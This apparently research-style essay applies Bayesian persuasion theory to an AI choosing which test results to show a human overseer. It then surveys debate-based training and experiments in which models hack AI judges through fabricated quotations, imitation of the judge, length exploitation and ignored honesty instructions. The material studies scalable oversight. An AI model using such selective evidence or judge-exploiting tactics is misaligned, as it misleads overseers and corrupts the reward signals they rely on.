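An AI can also steer a verdict without saying anything false, by choosing which tests to run and which results to show. The basic economic model of this is called Bayesian persuasion. The sender commits in advance to a rule that determines what evidence the receiver will see in each case. The receiver knows the rule and updates her belief correctly on whatever evidence appears. She can work out what the evidence means from the rule, whereas in cheap talk she has to infer what a message means from the sender's motives.

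### A test that is just convincing enough

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report the full result. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. He does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It incriminates 60% of defendants, half of whom are guilty, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

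Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average to her prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%. Evidence that made her more than 50% sure of guilt would be wasted because she already convicts at 50%, and so would evidence that left her 20% sure, because she would acquit just as she does at 0%.

Suppose the engineer's AI wants every program accepted. She gives each program a 25% chance of being correct and accepts it if evidence raises that chance to at least 60%, which is the right threshold if accepting a faulty program is 1.5 times as bad as rejecting a correct one. Out of 36 programs, 9 are correct and 27 are faulty. The AI's best choice is a test that passes all 9 correct programs and 6 of the faulty ones. A program that passes then has a 9/15 = 60% chance of being correct, so she accepts all 15. She is wrong about 6 of the 36 programs, or 16.7%. If she rejected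 everything, she would be wrong about 9, or 25%, but all her mistakes would be the less serious kind. If a rejected correct program counts as 1 unit of harm and an accepted faulty one as 1.5, both policies cause 9 units, so the test leaves her no better off, while the AI gets 15 programs accepted instead of none.

### Whether training commits a model to a rule

A trained model resembles a committed sender in that its weights, and therefore its rule for choosing evidence, are fixed before it receives the program. Training favoured that rule for its average reward over many questions. But the engineer also has to know the rule. She can estimate it by running the model on programs whose faults she already knows, as long as the model selects evidence the same way when she isn't testing it. A model still in training is not bound to any rule, because the next update can change how it chooses evidence.

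Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if the sender may hide results, as long as the receiver knows which investigation the sender chose and the sender can't fake the results it shows. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, go further and let the sender choose tests in secret, run them and show only the results it likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run.

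In their example, half of all products are good and a buyer needs to be 75% sure before adopting one. A seller limited to one test would pick a test that passes every good product and a third of the bad ones. Now suppose that after each test there is an even chance that the seller can run another. In equilibrium the seller picks a stricter test that passes only a fifth of bad products. It repeats this test as often as it can and shows a single pass if it gets one. A bad product still has a one-third chance of producing at least one pass, so a buyer who allows for the hidden repeats is again 75% sure after seeing a pass. The result requires that the seller can always run at least one test and that the buyer has some response that is at least as bad for the seller as every outcome of the original plan. The second condition holds whenever the seller cares only about what the buyer does.

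If the buyer thinks the seller ran the lenient test only once when the seller ran it twice, she will be too confident in the product. With two runs, a bad product has a 5/9 chance of producing a pass, so she should be only 64% sure the product is good. Similarly, an engineer who sees one clean result from an AI needs some idea of how many tests it might have run.

An engineer who can't inspect the rule may still notice how often the AI reports a pass. *Credible Persuasion* (2022) studies a sender that can swap messages between cases as long as each message's overall frequency stays the same. An AI that values all approvals equally gains nothing by swapping. An AI that gains most when faulty programs are approved would report passes for those programs, so the engineer should ignore its reports even if she can check their frequencies.

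Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that when the receiver reasons correctly, a sender can gain no more from any other form of communication than from committing to a strategy in advance. In the running example, an approval-seeking AI can therefore get at most 15 of the 36 programs accepted on average, as long as the engineer understands its strategy and has the right topic prior.

### A judge who discounts the evidence

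Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, replace the perfect reasoner with a biased receiver, who moves only part of the way from her prior to the belief that the evidence justifies:

her belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian belief.

She follows Bayes' rule when α = 1 and ignores the evidence when α = 0. Pan and colleagues use the formula to describe people who give too little weight to advice from algorithms.

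The same formula follows exactly from an honesty prior. Suppose the engineer thinks that a report follows the published rule with probability α. Otherwise, she thinks, it is noise: someone drew it at random, with the same overall frequencies, regardless of whether the program is correct. Let p be her topic prior, π(s | correct) the probability that the rule produces report s for a correct program, and P(s) the overall frequency of s. Under either hypothesis s appears with probability P(s), so Bayes' rule gives

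P(correct | s) = p[α π(s | correct) + (1 − α)P(s)] / P(s).

The first part, p π(s | correct)/P(s), is the belief she would reach if she trusted the report fully, and it gets weight α. The second part is (1 − α)p. Because s is equally probable under both hypotheses, a single report never changes her trust in the AI. If the AI always follows the rule, she is reasoning correctly from a mistaken prior about its honesty, and her verdicts match those of someone who updates badly.

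### Where distrust stops helping

For her belief to reach a threshold q, the evidence has to justify a belief of at least

p + (q − p)/α.

This comes to 60% at α = 1 and 75% at α = 0.7 when p = 0.25 and q = 0.60, the values Pan and colleagues use in their illustration. To persuade the more distrustful engineer, the AI needs a stricter test that passes only 3 of the 27 faulty programs, so a program that passes has a 9/12 = 75% chance of being correct. The table assumes that the AI knows α and picks the weakest test that still persuades the engineer.

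| Trust α | Belief a pass must justify | Programs accepted, of 36 | Faulty ones among them | Wrong verdicts | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 15 | 6 | 16.7% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 75% | 12 | 3 | 8.3% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.7 |
| 0.467 | 100% | 9 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Below 0.467 | no evidence is enough | 0 | 0 | 25% | 9 |

Mild distrust helps the engineer because the AI wants her approval and has to offer better evidence to get it. At α = 0.467, only a perfect test persuades her. Just below that, even a perfect test leaves her less than 60% confident, so no test can win her approval and she rejects everything. A tiny fall in trust takes her from the best possible result to one as harmful as believing every report. Pan and colleagues prove that a receiver with this bias never does worse on average than she would with no evidence. This is consistent with the last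 column, where the harm never exceeds 9.

The benefit of mild distrust depends on the AI knowing about it. An AI that expects full trust picks the 60% test. An engineer with α = 0.7 is then only 49.5% sure after a pass, so she rejects everything and is wrong 25% of the time instead of 8.3%. If the AI instead underrates her trust and plans for α = 0.5, it gives her better evidence than she would have insisted on, and she is wrong only 1.3% of the time.

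When the receiver has more than two options, she can also benefit if the sender doesn't know her bias, because it then can't tailor its evidence to that bias. In a three-action example from Pan and colleagues, she gains a third of a unit from a sender that knows her bias and nothing from one that doesn't. With a slightly different bias, she gains 0.25 from the sender that knows it and 0.3 from the one that doesn't.

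An AI can protect itself against small misjudgements by leaving a margin. Chen and Lin (2023), in *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*, show that if each action is uniquely best in some state of the world, a sender loses little by planning for a receiver who makes small errors. In the engineer's case, a test that justifies 62% instead of 60% works on anyone with α above about 0.95, and lowers the acceptance rate only from 41.7% to 40.3%. They also prove that a sender can't do much better against a receiver who makes such small errors than against a perfect reasoner. This limit doesn't hold when the receiver learns how to respond by trial and error, and they give an example in which the sender does much better.

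### How fast an AI can find the threshold

An AI that doesn't know α can learn it from her verdicts. Each time it shows a pass that justifies some known belief, her verdict shows whether that belief was enough for her to approve. If the AI shows evidence that is slightly too strong, it loses a few approvals of faulty programs, but if the evidence is slightly too weak, it loses every approval until it corrects the mistake.

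Pan and colleagues therefore have the sender approach the threshold from the safe side, starting with a very low estimate of her trust. The sender raises this estimate in equal steps, weakening the evidence each time, until she rejects a pass. It then returns to the last estimate that worked and continues with a much smaller step, the square of the previous one.

Suppose the engineer's trust is 0.7 and the AI knows only that it lies between 0.467 and 1. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256, the engineer would accept 14 passes and reject four, and the AI would then know that her trust is between 0.697 and 0.701. Only about a third of programs produce a pass, so the AI would need about 55 programs.

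Over T rounds, the sender's total loss compared with a sender that knew α from the start grows extremely slowly, no faster than log log T. Going from a thousand programs to a million adds only a fixed amount to this bound, and going from a million to a trillion adds the same amount again. Pan and colleagues also prove that no method can make the loss grow at a slower rate. So if the AI sees an engineer's verdicts and her level of trust stays the same, keeping that level secret protects her only briefly. Pan and colleagues leave open how much noisy verdicts would slow the learning.

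### Judges with other biases

The cliff at 0.467 comes from the way this judge discounts evidence. If she thinks any report has a 60% chance of being noise, even a conclusive one can't raise her belief above 55%. A judge might instead raise every likelihood ratio to a power β below 1, which weakens the evidence without capping it. At β = 0.5, she treats a ratio of 16 as if it were 4. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) calls this geometric underreaction.

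To go from 25% to 60%, she has to treat the ratio as 4.5. At β = 0.7, the AI has to supply a ratio of 8.6, and she is wrong 8.7% of the time, almost the same as with α = 0.7. At β = 0.5, she is wrong 3.7% of the time. As β falls further, the error shrinks towards zero with no sudden drop, because conclusive evidence still convinces her. At β = 2, she overreacts to evidence, so a ratio of 2.1 is enough, and she is wrong 35% of the time, which is worse than if she never listened to the AI.

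The choice of formula depends on what the engineer doubts. If she has only the AI's word that a test ran properly, the linear formula and its cliff apply. If she can read the faulty line herself but gives it too little weight, the geometric formula is a closer fit.

De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, treat both formulas as cases of a much larger class, in which the receiver's belief is some fixed distortion of the correct one. They show that the sender can find its best plan by the same method as with a perfect reasoner. If different correct beliefs always lead to different distorted ones, no way of updating in this class is better or worse for the sender in every situation. In one of their examples, a customer who is biased against a product makes better purchases on average, as the mildly distrustful engineer does. The published version, de Clippel and Zhang (2022),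 also examines when persuasion harms the receiver.

Evidence can harm the engineer if her topic prior is wrong. Suppose she trusts the AI fully and thinks 25% of programs are correct, when only 10% are. The AI's test passes all the correct programs and 2/9 of the faulty ones, and she accepts every program that passes. She is wrong 20% of the time, but would have been wrong only 10% of the time if she had rejected every program. The guarantee that evidence never hurts her assumes that she applies her discount to the right prior.

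Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, analyse a sender and receiver who know that their priors differ. They find that the sender can almost always gain by choosing the right test if there are three or more possible states and the receiver's action equals her expected value of the state. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a project. The project's benefit could be 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects, which is 1.7. The politician expects only 1.1, and so thinks a test that revealed the true benefit would probably lower the bureaucrat's effort.

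A test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5 works better for the politician. If it isn't 1.5, the bureaucrat's expectation rises to 1.83. The politician gives this result a 90% chance and the bureaucrat gives it 60%, so the politician expects average effort to rise to 1.8. An AI that knows the base rates better than its overseer could likewise favour tests whose results she will misjudge.

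### When the distrust is deserved

In the table above, the AI always follows the published rule and the engineer is wrong to doubt it. If her doubts are accurate, her gain disappears. With α = 0.7 she still accepts 12 of 36 programs, but three in ten of the reports are now noise, so on average only 7.2 of the 12 are correct. She accepts 4.8 faulty programs and rejects 1.8 correct ones, which causes 9 units of harm, the same as with no evidence. Mild distrust helped her in the table only because the AI was more reliable than she thought.

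Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, study doubts that are accurate and more specific. A sender commissions a report and, with some known probability, can replace the result with whatever message it prefers. In the engineer's case, an AI that interferes always reports a pass, so she now needs to be at least 78% sure that it didn't interfere, instead of 47%, before she accepts any program. Above 78%, the AI tightens the official test just enough to offset its interference, and she still accepts 15 programs, 6 of them faulty. Below 78%, she rejects everything. Her harm is 9 units at every level of credibility.

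Lipnowski and colleagues find that lower credibility can help the receiver when she has a middle option. In their example, the receiver is a firm that can invest a lot, a little or nothing, and the economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one. A small investment earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The country's leader wants as much investment as possible and commissions a report from the central bank.

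If the bank is fully independent, the leader asks for a vague report that is right 75% of the time. The firm invests a lot after good news and a little after bad news, and earns 1/4 on average, as it would with no report. If the leader can override the bank a third of the time, the vague report no longer persuades the firm to invest a lot, so the leader has to commission a fully accurate one to make good news believable. The firm's average profit rises to 1/3, because it learns for certain when to invest nothing. If the leader can override the bank more often than that, even an accurate report isn't credible enough, and the firm's average profit falls back to 1/4.

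For an engineer, the middle option might be a limited trial of the program. An AI she fully trusts can keep its bad news vague enough that she still runs the trial. Justified doubt can force the AI to reveal outright failures, but here too the outcome changes abruptly at some level of doubt.

### Showing evidence more than once

An AI that can't persuade the engineer with one report may try several. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies a receiver who applies the linear discount to each message and then treats the result as her new prior. At α = 0.4, one conclusive report that the program is correct raises the engineer's belief from 25% to 55%, which isn't enough for her to accept. A second raises it to 73%, and she accepts. Two reports lower the cliff from α = 0.467 to 0.27, and three lower it to 0.19.

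A second round therefore greatly helps a very distrustful engineer. At α = 0.4, she is wrong about 1.5% of the time, compared with 25% after a single round, even if the AI gets as many approvals as it can by weakening both tests as far as she will tolerate. For an engineer with α = 0.7, two well-chosen tests can raise the error slightly, from 8.3% to about 10%.

Part of the AI's extra gain comes from the fact that the overseer never rules anything out. After a conclusive report that a program is faulty, she still gives it a 7.5% chance of being correct, so another test can occasionally persuade her. Azrieli and Das prove that a sender gains from several rounds whenever there are two possible actions, the sender always wants the same one, and the receiver's bias has this linear form. They also show that the sender's power stays limited however many rounds it gets.

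Kobayashi identifies the property that determines whether timing matters. If a receiver reaches the same belief whether she processes signals together or one at a time, the sender gains nothing by spreading them out. Bayes' rule and geometric underreaction have this property, but the linear discount and base-rate neglect (giving too little weight to what one knew beforehand) don't. An engineer who takes the square root of her prior odds at every update would drift from 25% to 37% after a round that contained no information. An AI could therefore shift her belief by prolonging the conversation before showing her a test.

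Repeated reports get her past the cliff only if she doubts each one separately. If she thinks the AI as a whole is either reliable or a source of noise that would repeat itself, she learns nothing new from the second report. At α = 0.4 she stays at 55%, and the cliff does not move.

### Adding an opponent

Gentzkow and Kamenica extended the persuasion model to several competing senders in 2017. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, Ravindran and Cui (2020) study the case closest to debate, in which one sender's gain is the other's loss. Each sender can run its own tests, with errors independent of the other's. With only two possible states, such as correct and faulty, the senders reveal the truth in every equilibrium if at least one of them cares what the receiver believes.

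The engineer's example shows why. If Alice's test leaves the engineer exactly 60% sure, Bob can run a further test that exposes some of the faulty programs, which she will then reject. If the evidence leaves the engineer at 50%, Alice is losing and has a reason to add more evidence. Unless the engineer is certain, either Alice or Bob may gain from further evidence, so neither can safely stop at a test that is just convincing enough. For an engineer who trusts the evidence fully, competition between Alice and Bob reduces the error from 16.7% to zero.

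The same argument applies to an engineer who discounts the evidence, if she weighs all of it together before applying her discount and α is above 0.467. Below 0.467, the opponent doesn't help, because no evidence can change her verdict. Neither debater then gains or loses from what she learns, so the theorem's condition fails. Even if both revealed everything, she would be at most 60% sure that a correct program was correct, and would still reject it. The cliff comes from a limit on how far evidence can change her belief. A second debater doesn't raise that limit unless she doubts the two separately, which she has little reason to do when they are copies of one model.

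For an engineer who starts out inclined to accept, there is also a level of trust below which she accepts a program even after a debater proves it faulty. Suppose she thinks a program is 80% likely to be correct and gives α = 0.2 to anything an AI shows her. If Bob proves that the program is faulty, her belief falls only to 64%, and she still accepts it. Either debater can overcome her distrust only with evidence she can check without taking an AI's word for it, such as a faulty line that she reads herself.

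## What verdicts biased by trust teach the models in training

When developers train models by debate, the judge's verdict is also the reward, so a correct verdict can still teach the wrong thing. A judge who always trusts an honest AI may reach the right verdict every time, but, as Roger warned about open consultancy, she would reward false answers just as much, and training could not correct them. The incentive to be honest depends on how much more the judge rewards honesty than dishonesty.

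### A judge who gives her honest opinion

Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued on the forum LessWrong that a judge who simply picks the answer she thinks is true will train debaters badly, whether or not she trusts them. In his example, the judge can add only two numbers at a time and wants the AIs to add a long list. One debater says the list adds up to 91, with the first half adding up to 50 and the second to 41. The other disputes one of the halves, the first debater splits that half again, and they continue until they reach two numbers that the judge can add herself.

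A judge who distrusts the debaters can't use most of this. If the list has 1,024 numbers, nine splits lead to a single pair, so she checks one pair out of 512 and has only the debaters' word for the rest. She still doesn't know what the list adds up to, so the debater who laid out the halves gains nothing by it.

Once training works, a trusting judge expects the debater who answers first to have taken the true answer, so she treats the second debater's objections as probable lies. Even if the second debater catches the first in a false statement, she may dismiss it as a slip that doesn't affect the answer. Demski wrote an imaginary debate in which the first debater wins while refusing to break its total into parts. The judge already trusts it, so any further claim could only expose it to attack.

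The same training run could suffer from both problems, since the judge has good reason to distrust the debaters early on and to trust them later. Demski accepted that moderate trust might work, but wanted to see the argument for it. He also rejected two simpler rules. One, used in high-school debating, treats a claim as established if nobody rebuts it, which rewards whoever speaks last. Under the other, the first debater to state a recognisable falsehood loses, which would reward debaters for saying as little as possible.

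### What an unchallenged claim is worth

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, replied with a different rule. If N + 1 rounds remain and neither debater challenges the other, the judge should answer as if each could have defended every statement in a debate of N rounds. With no rounds left, she gives her best guess. If the debaters disagree about a statement, they debate it next, and the judge decides the whole debate on that statement alone. Under this rule, a debater who supports its total with two halves beats one who offers neither support nor a challenge, so debaters gain by giving steps that can be checked.

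This rule relies on the opponent's skill instead of the speaker's honesty. Suppose Alice's total is false because of one wrong pair, and let c be the probability that Bob knows which pair it is and leads the judge to it. Otherwise, he picks a path at random and has a 1 in 512 chance of reaching it. The pair the judge adds therefore matches Alice's figure with probability (1 − c) × 511/512. If Alice's total is true, the pair always matches, so the likelihood ratio is about 1/(1 − c). One matching pair multiplies the odds that Alice is right by about ten if c is 0.9, but barely changes them if c is 0. Demski's distrustful judge can therefore learn a lot from one pair if she thinks Bob wants to win and knows where to look.

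Christiano conceded that his assumption is false early in training, when the debaters can't yet find each other's errors. Even at the end of training, a judge can infer from silence only that neither debater expects to gain much from a challenge. He called it an open research question how much a judge can infer when both answers would survive a debate of a given length.

### Taking away the first speaker's advantage

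Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested making the roles symmetric by having both debaters answer at the same time, defend their own answer and attack the other's. The judge would then have no reason to favour the first speaker. Demski replied that the debaters are usually copies of one network and will tend to give the same answer, which leaves them nothing to debate. Shah proposed drawing new answers until they differ, or moving on to another question. Demski objected that skipping these questions would leave the network with no training on mistakes that both copies make. Shah also suggested forcing the answers to differ and correcting for this statistically, and Demski agreed that some version of this would probably work.

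Demski suggested letting one debater choose first but hiding which one, though he saw that a debater might persuade the judge that its opponent's answer looks like a reaction to its own. He agreed that assigning sides on yes-or-no questions, as Vanessa Kosoy had proposed, would largely remove his worry. But the most useful answer is often "it depends" or "both are wrong", and with assigned sides, no debater would defend it.

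Kosoy warned that symmetric roles might not be enough when debaters choose their own answers. As the answers improve, a judge may get used to giving high scores and stop examining the arguments. Her trust would then rise during training even if she began with no opinion of the debaters.

The discussion produced several workable ways to remove the first speaker's advantage, but it did not establish that a judge can rely on unchallenged claims in very large arguments. Demski remained sceptical because a flaw might lie too deep for the debate to reach, or the debaters might argue in a circle too large for the judge to notice.

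### Telling the judge what to believe

OpenAI's debate team had already tried to fix the honesty prior by instruction. In its experiments in late 2019, people played both debaters and judges and argued about physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, set out the rules:

1. Each debater supports its position with two to four short claims and then objects to the other's argument.
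2. Each debater concedes or challenges each objection.
3. If any objection is under challenge and rounds remain, the next round is about one of these objections, and whoever wins that round wins the debate.
4. Otherwise, the judge decides the current round. If rounds remain, she assumes that the conceded objections are probably valid and that the other claims have no obvious flaw.

The team also told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims. A judge should assume that this debater never lies or misleads, so a debater who clearly lies loses, and any claim that both accept counts as true. If judges follow the instruction, an engineer who generally trusts AIs and one who doesn't will start from the same prior, that one debater is honest and each is equally likely to be the honest one.

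The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the best strategy. If honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy, however the judge treats debates between two liars. They had not worked out how the assumption would affect the training of actual models. Early in training, both copies may make the same mistake, and a judge who makes the assumption would accept it because they agree.

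The later rules also changed how debaters are rewarded. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a claim with a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever figure turns out to be closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, even though the judge makes no mistakes. They therefore replaced wins with a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident errors, so the honest debater scores higher on average.

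They also found that dishonest debaters could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, so the judge can't rely on the rule of trusting unchallenged claims. Honest arguments can look much the same. In one that they mapped out, the two sides' probabilities for the smallest claims were no further apart than 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. If trust shifts her confidence by even a few points, it can decide who gets the reward.

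### What different judges pay for honesty

A calculation shows how the judge's trust affects the proposer's incentive. An honest proposer gives the true answer and a dishonest one gives the false answer. The engineer has no opinion about the program and uses the 80/20 check from earlier. She can reward the proposer with 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, or with her stated probability that the answer is true. The table gives the average reward.

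| Judge's prior trust in the proposer | Verdict as reward: honest | Verdict as reward: dishonest | Probability as reward: honest | Probability as reward: dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting (90%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Neutral (50%) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Suspicious (10%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

When the reward is the engineer's verdict, an honest answer earns more than a dishonest one only if her trust is between 20% and 80%, the harmless band for this check. Outside that band, both answers earn the same reward. When the reward is the probability she assigns, the honest answer earns more at any level of trust short of certainty, but the difference is only 0.17 with the trusting or the suspicious judge, compared with 0.36 with the neutral judge. At 99% trust, the difference is 0.02.

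The extra reward for honesty may be too small to make up for the effort it takes. If finding the true answer requires extra reasoning, and the developers subtract 0.2 from the proposer's reward for it, the proposer does better by being honest only when the judge's trust is between about 13% and 87%. The same problem affects whether the proposer shows its work. Suppose the engineer can run her check only when it does, and otherwise gives a reward equal to her prior trust. An honest proposer then gains 0.18 by showing its work if she starts out neutral, but only 0.02 if she starts out trusting. This is a mild version of Demski's example of a debater who refuses to split its total.

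In debate, the critic gets whatever reward the proposer doesn't. When the verdict is the reward, a suspicious judge gives the critic 1 for any objection, and a trusting judge gives it 0 even for exposing a real flaw, so the critic has no reason to look for real flaws under either judge.

A wrong prior about the topic can make dishonesty more rewarding than honesty. Suppose the engineer is 80% sure that a correct program is faulty, and the reward for an answer is her stated probability that it is true. The trusting judge gives 0.79 for the true answer and 0.92 for the false one, the neutral judge gives 0.41 and 0.59, and the suspicious judge gives 0.08 and 0.21. All three therefore train the proposer to agree with their mistaken belief about the program.

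Some AI judges are as trusting as the one in the table. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes a judge that believed the AI arguing to it in consultancy about 90% of the time. If half the answers it heard were false, it must have accepted at least 80% of them. A follow-up paper, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), first trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, and then trained debaters against it. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got stronger.

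### Training against a fixed judge

The 2026 experiments used language models as judges. They show how training exploits a judge's weaknesses, but not how much of a weakness came from trust, because none of them measured a judge's prior belief about the AI's honesty or varied what the judge believed about the AI.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution and was rewarded with the share of eight sampled verdicts that accepted it. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge gave its verdicts and received 1 minus Alice's reward. The researchers used the correct answers only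 to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correctness directly.

In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at the task. The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth. With debate, the verdicts stayed informative for much longer and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, compared with 72.6% in the baseline and 77.3% with correctness as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Holding the peak matters more than the two-point gain over the baseline, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

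Baseline Alice learned to write passages that imitated the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights were frozen and it kept no memory of earlier solutions, so the change must have come from what Alice wrote. A human judge's replies could also shrink as the judge came to trust her through experience, as in the reputation models, but this experiment leaves that effect out.

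The improvement depended on a limit on Bob's critiques. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every question, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and penalised Bob for exceeding them. This stopped him from dominating, although at 150 words he used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally still dominated. The limits also left him less room to explain a subtle error. The researchers think that, with current models and protocols, debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

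Bob's instructions had little effect on what he learned. In one version, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, but he got more reward whenever the judge rejected Alice. By late in training he rarely conceded, and he behaved the same way as a Bob instructed to attack. Alice similarly stopped following an instruction to give wrong answers, because correct ones won more often. Training will therefore override an instruction to be honest if the judge's verdicts reward something else.

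When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob fabricated quotations from Alice's solution and often persuaded the judge. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy rose almost to the level she reached with the stronger judge and no reply. In another test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward Bob when he led the judge to the right verdict. He improved only slowly, although a separate run showed that he could learn to recognise correct solutions. The researchers suggest that the judge was stubborn or its feedback was noisy. A distrustful judge would also slow Bob's progress, but this test can't distinguish distrust from those other causes.

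They contrast their results with concurrent work in which the proposer's accuracy rose even though the critic was fooling the judge with spurious objections. This fits the reward table, where a suspicious judge whose stated probability is the reward still gives true answers a higher reward than false ones, even though verdicts can become less accurate overall.

### Whether the critic also needs training

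Kenton and colleagues found that preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and they take this to show that the critic must train alongside the proposer. The research group Arcadia Alignment found no clear benefit from improving the critic. The group imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the best critiques added almost nothing.

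The two results may be compatible. Selection can only pick out tricks that already appear in the samples, while a model in training can find a trick on one question and use it on all the others, as Alice did by imitating the judge. Arcadia's main tests also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

Arcadia's critics had no private reasoning, so they often listed and withdrew several supposed flaws before finding a real one. By then, the researchers say, the judge would be very suspicious of the critic. The judge may therefore give the critic little credit for the real flaw.

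### Whether the judge checks what the critic says

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a weaker model's verdicts as a reward signal but did not train any model on them. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared these verdicts with those from open consultancy, where the judge heard only the proposer.

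The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, with gains of 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. In these pairings, the judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting correct ones hardly changed. Accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable for training than rejecting fewer correct ones, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it.

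In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge took its objections as testimony and summarised them. When one of these judges heard only the proposer, it did its own checking in 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. When it also heard a critic, that fell to 16–31%. The critic's advantage and the judge's own checking failed in the same two pairings, so the five pairings can't show how much each one matters.

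Before hearing any argument, two of the three judges that the critic helped accepted too many wrong answers, while the third, Claude Opus 4.5, rejected too many correct ones. The critic's main effect on Opus was that it accepted more correct answers. The judges' initial biases are the closest thing to an honesty prior in the 2026 experiments. But Elasky and colleagues measured them from verdicts on the proposed answers, so a judge that found the problems hard would look the same as one that distrusted the proposer.

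### How soon a model learns to fool its judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, asked whether the judge's own ability or the ability gap between judge and model determines how fast and how far training fools the judge. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 combinations with different judges. Each judge saw a solution but no answer key, and said whether the final answer was correct.

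The judges' acceptance rates rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded them, but average accuracy never rose by more than four points. With its smallest judge, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the acceptance rate reached 100%. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the smaller model still made no clear gain, but the larger model gained 5.4 points, so the judge had limited its improvement.

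Laying out the steps of a solution helps a judge catch errors only if the judge checks them. In one solution that fooled a strong judge, the model showed every step but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones were fooled less deeply. The evidence on how quickly judges were fooled is weaker. In one comparison planned in advance, the combination with the larger gap was fooled 3.5 times sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if a large gap protected the judge. But 12 combinations were too few to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's ability.

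We can learn little about trust from this design. Wang adjusted each judge's scores to fit the initial answers, which removes much of any general tendency to say yes. The training method compared each answer only with seven others to the same question, so an honesty prior that raised all eight rewards equally would have had no effect. A prior that caused the judge to overlook errors would have made it worse at telling answers apart, and Wang's results suggest that such a judge is easier to fool.

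A model also has to come across a judge's weakness before training can teach the model to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found* (2026) describes a judge built to accept any answer written in a particular format. A model that already sometimes used the format began exploiting the judge at step 150, after about 300 such answers had earned a reward. Another model used the format in only five of 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. By the same logic, training can teach a model to exploit a judge's trust only if the model sometimes writes in a way that affects that trust.

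### Incentives the models fail to learn

Even when a judge rewards honesty, training isn't guaranteed to produce honest models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models in the prover-estimator protocol, using stronger models to answer the final questions. The trained models exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into strategies that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what this kind of training can learn. Their starting model had only about a billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about larger ones.

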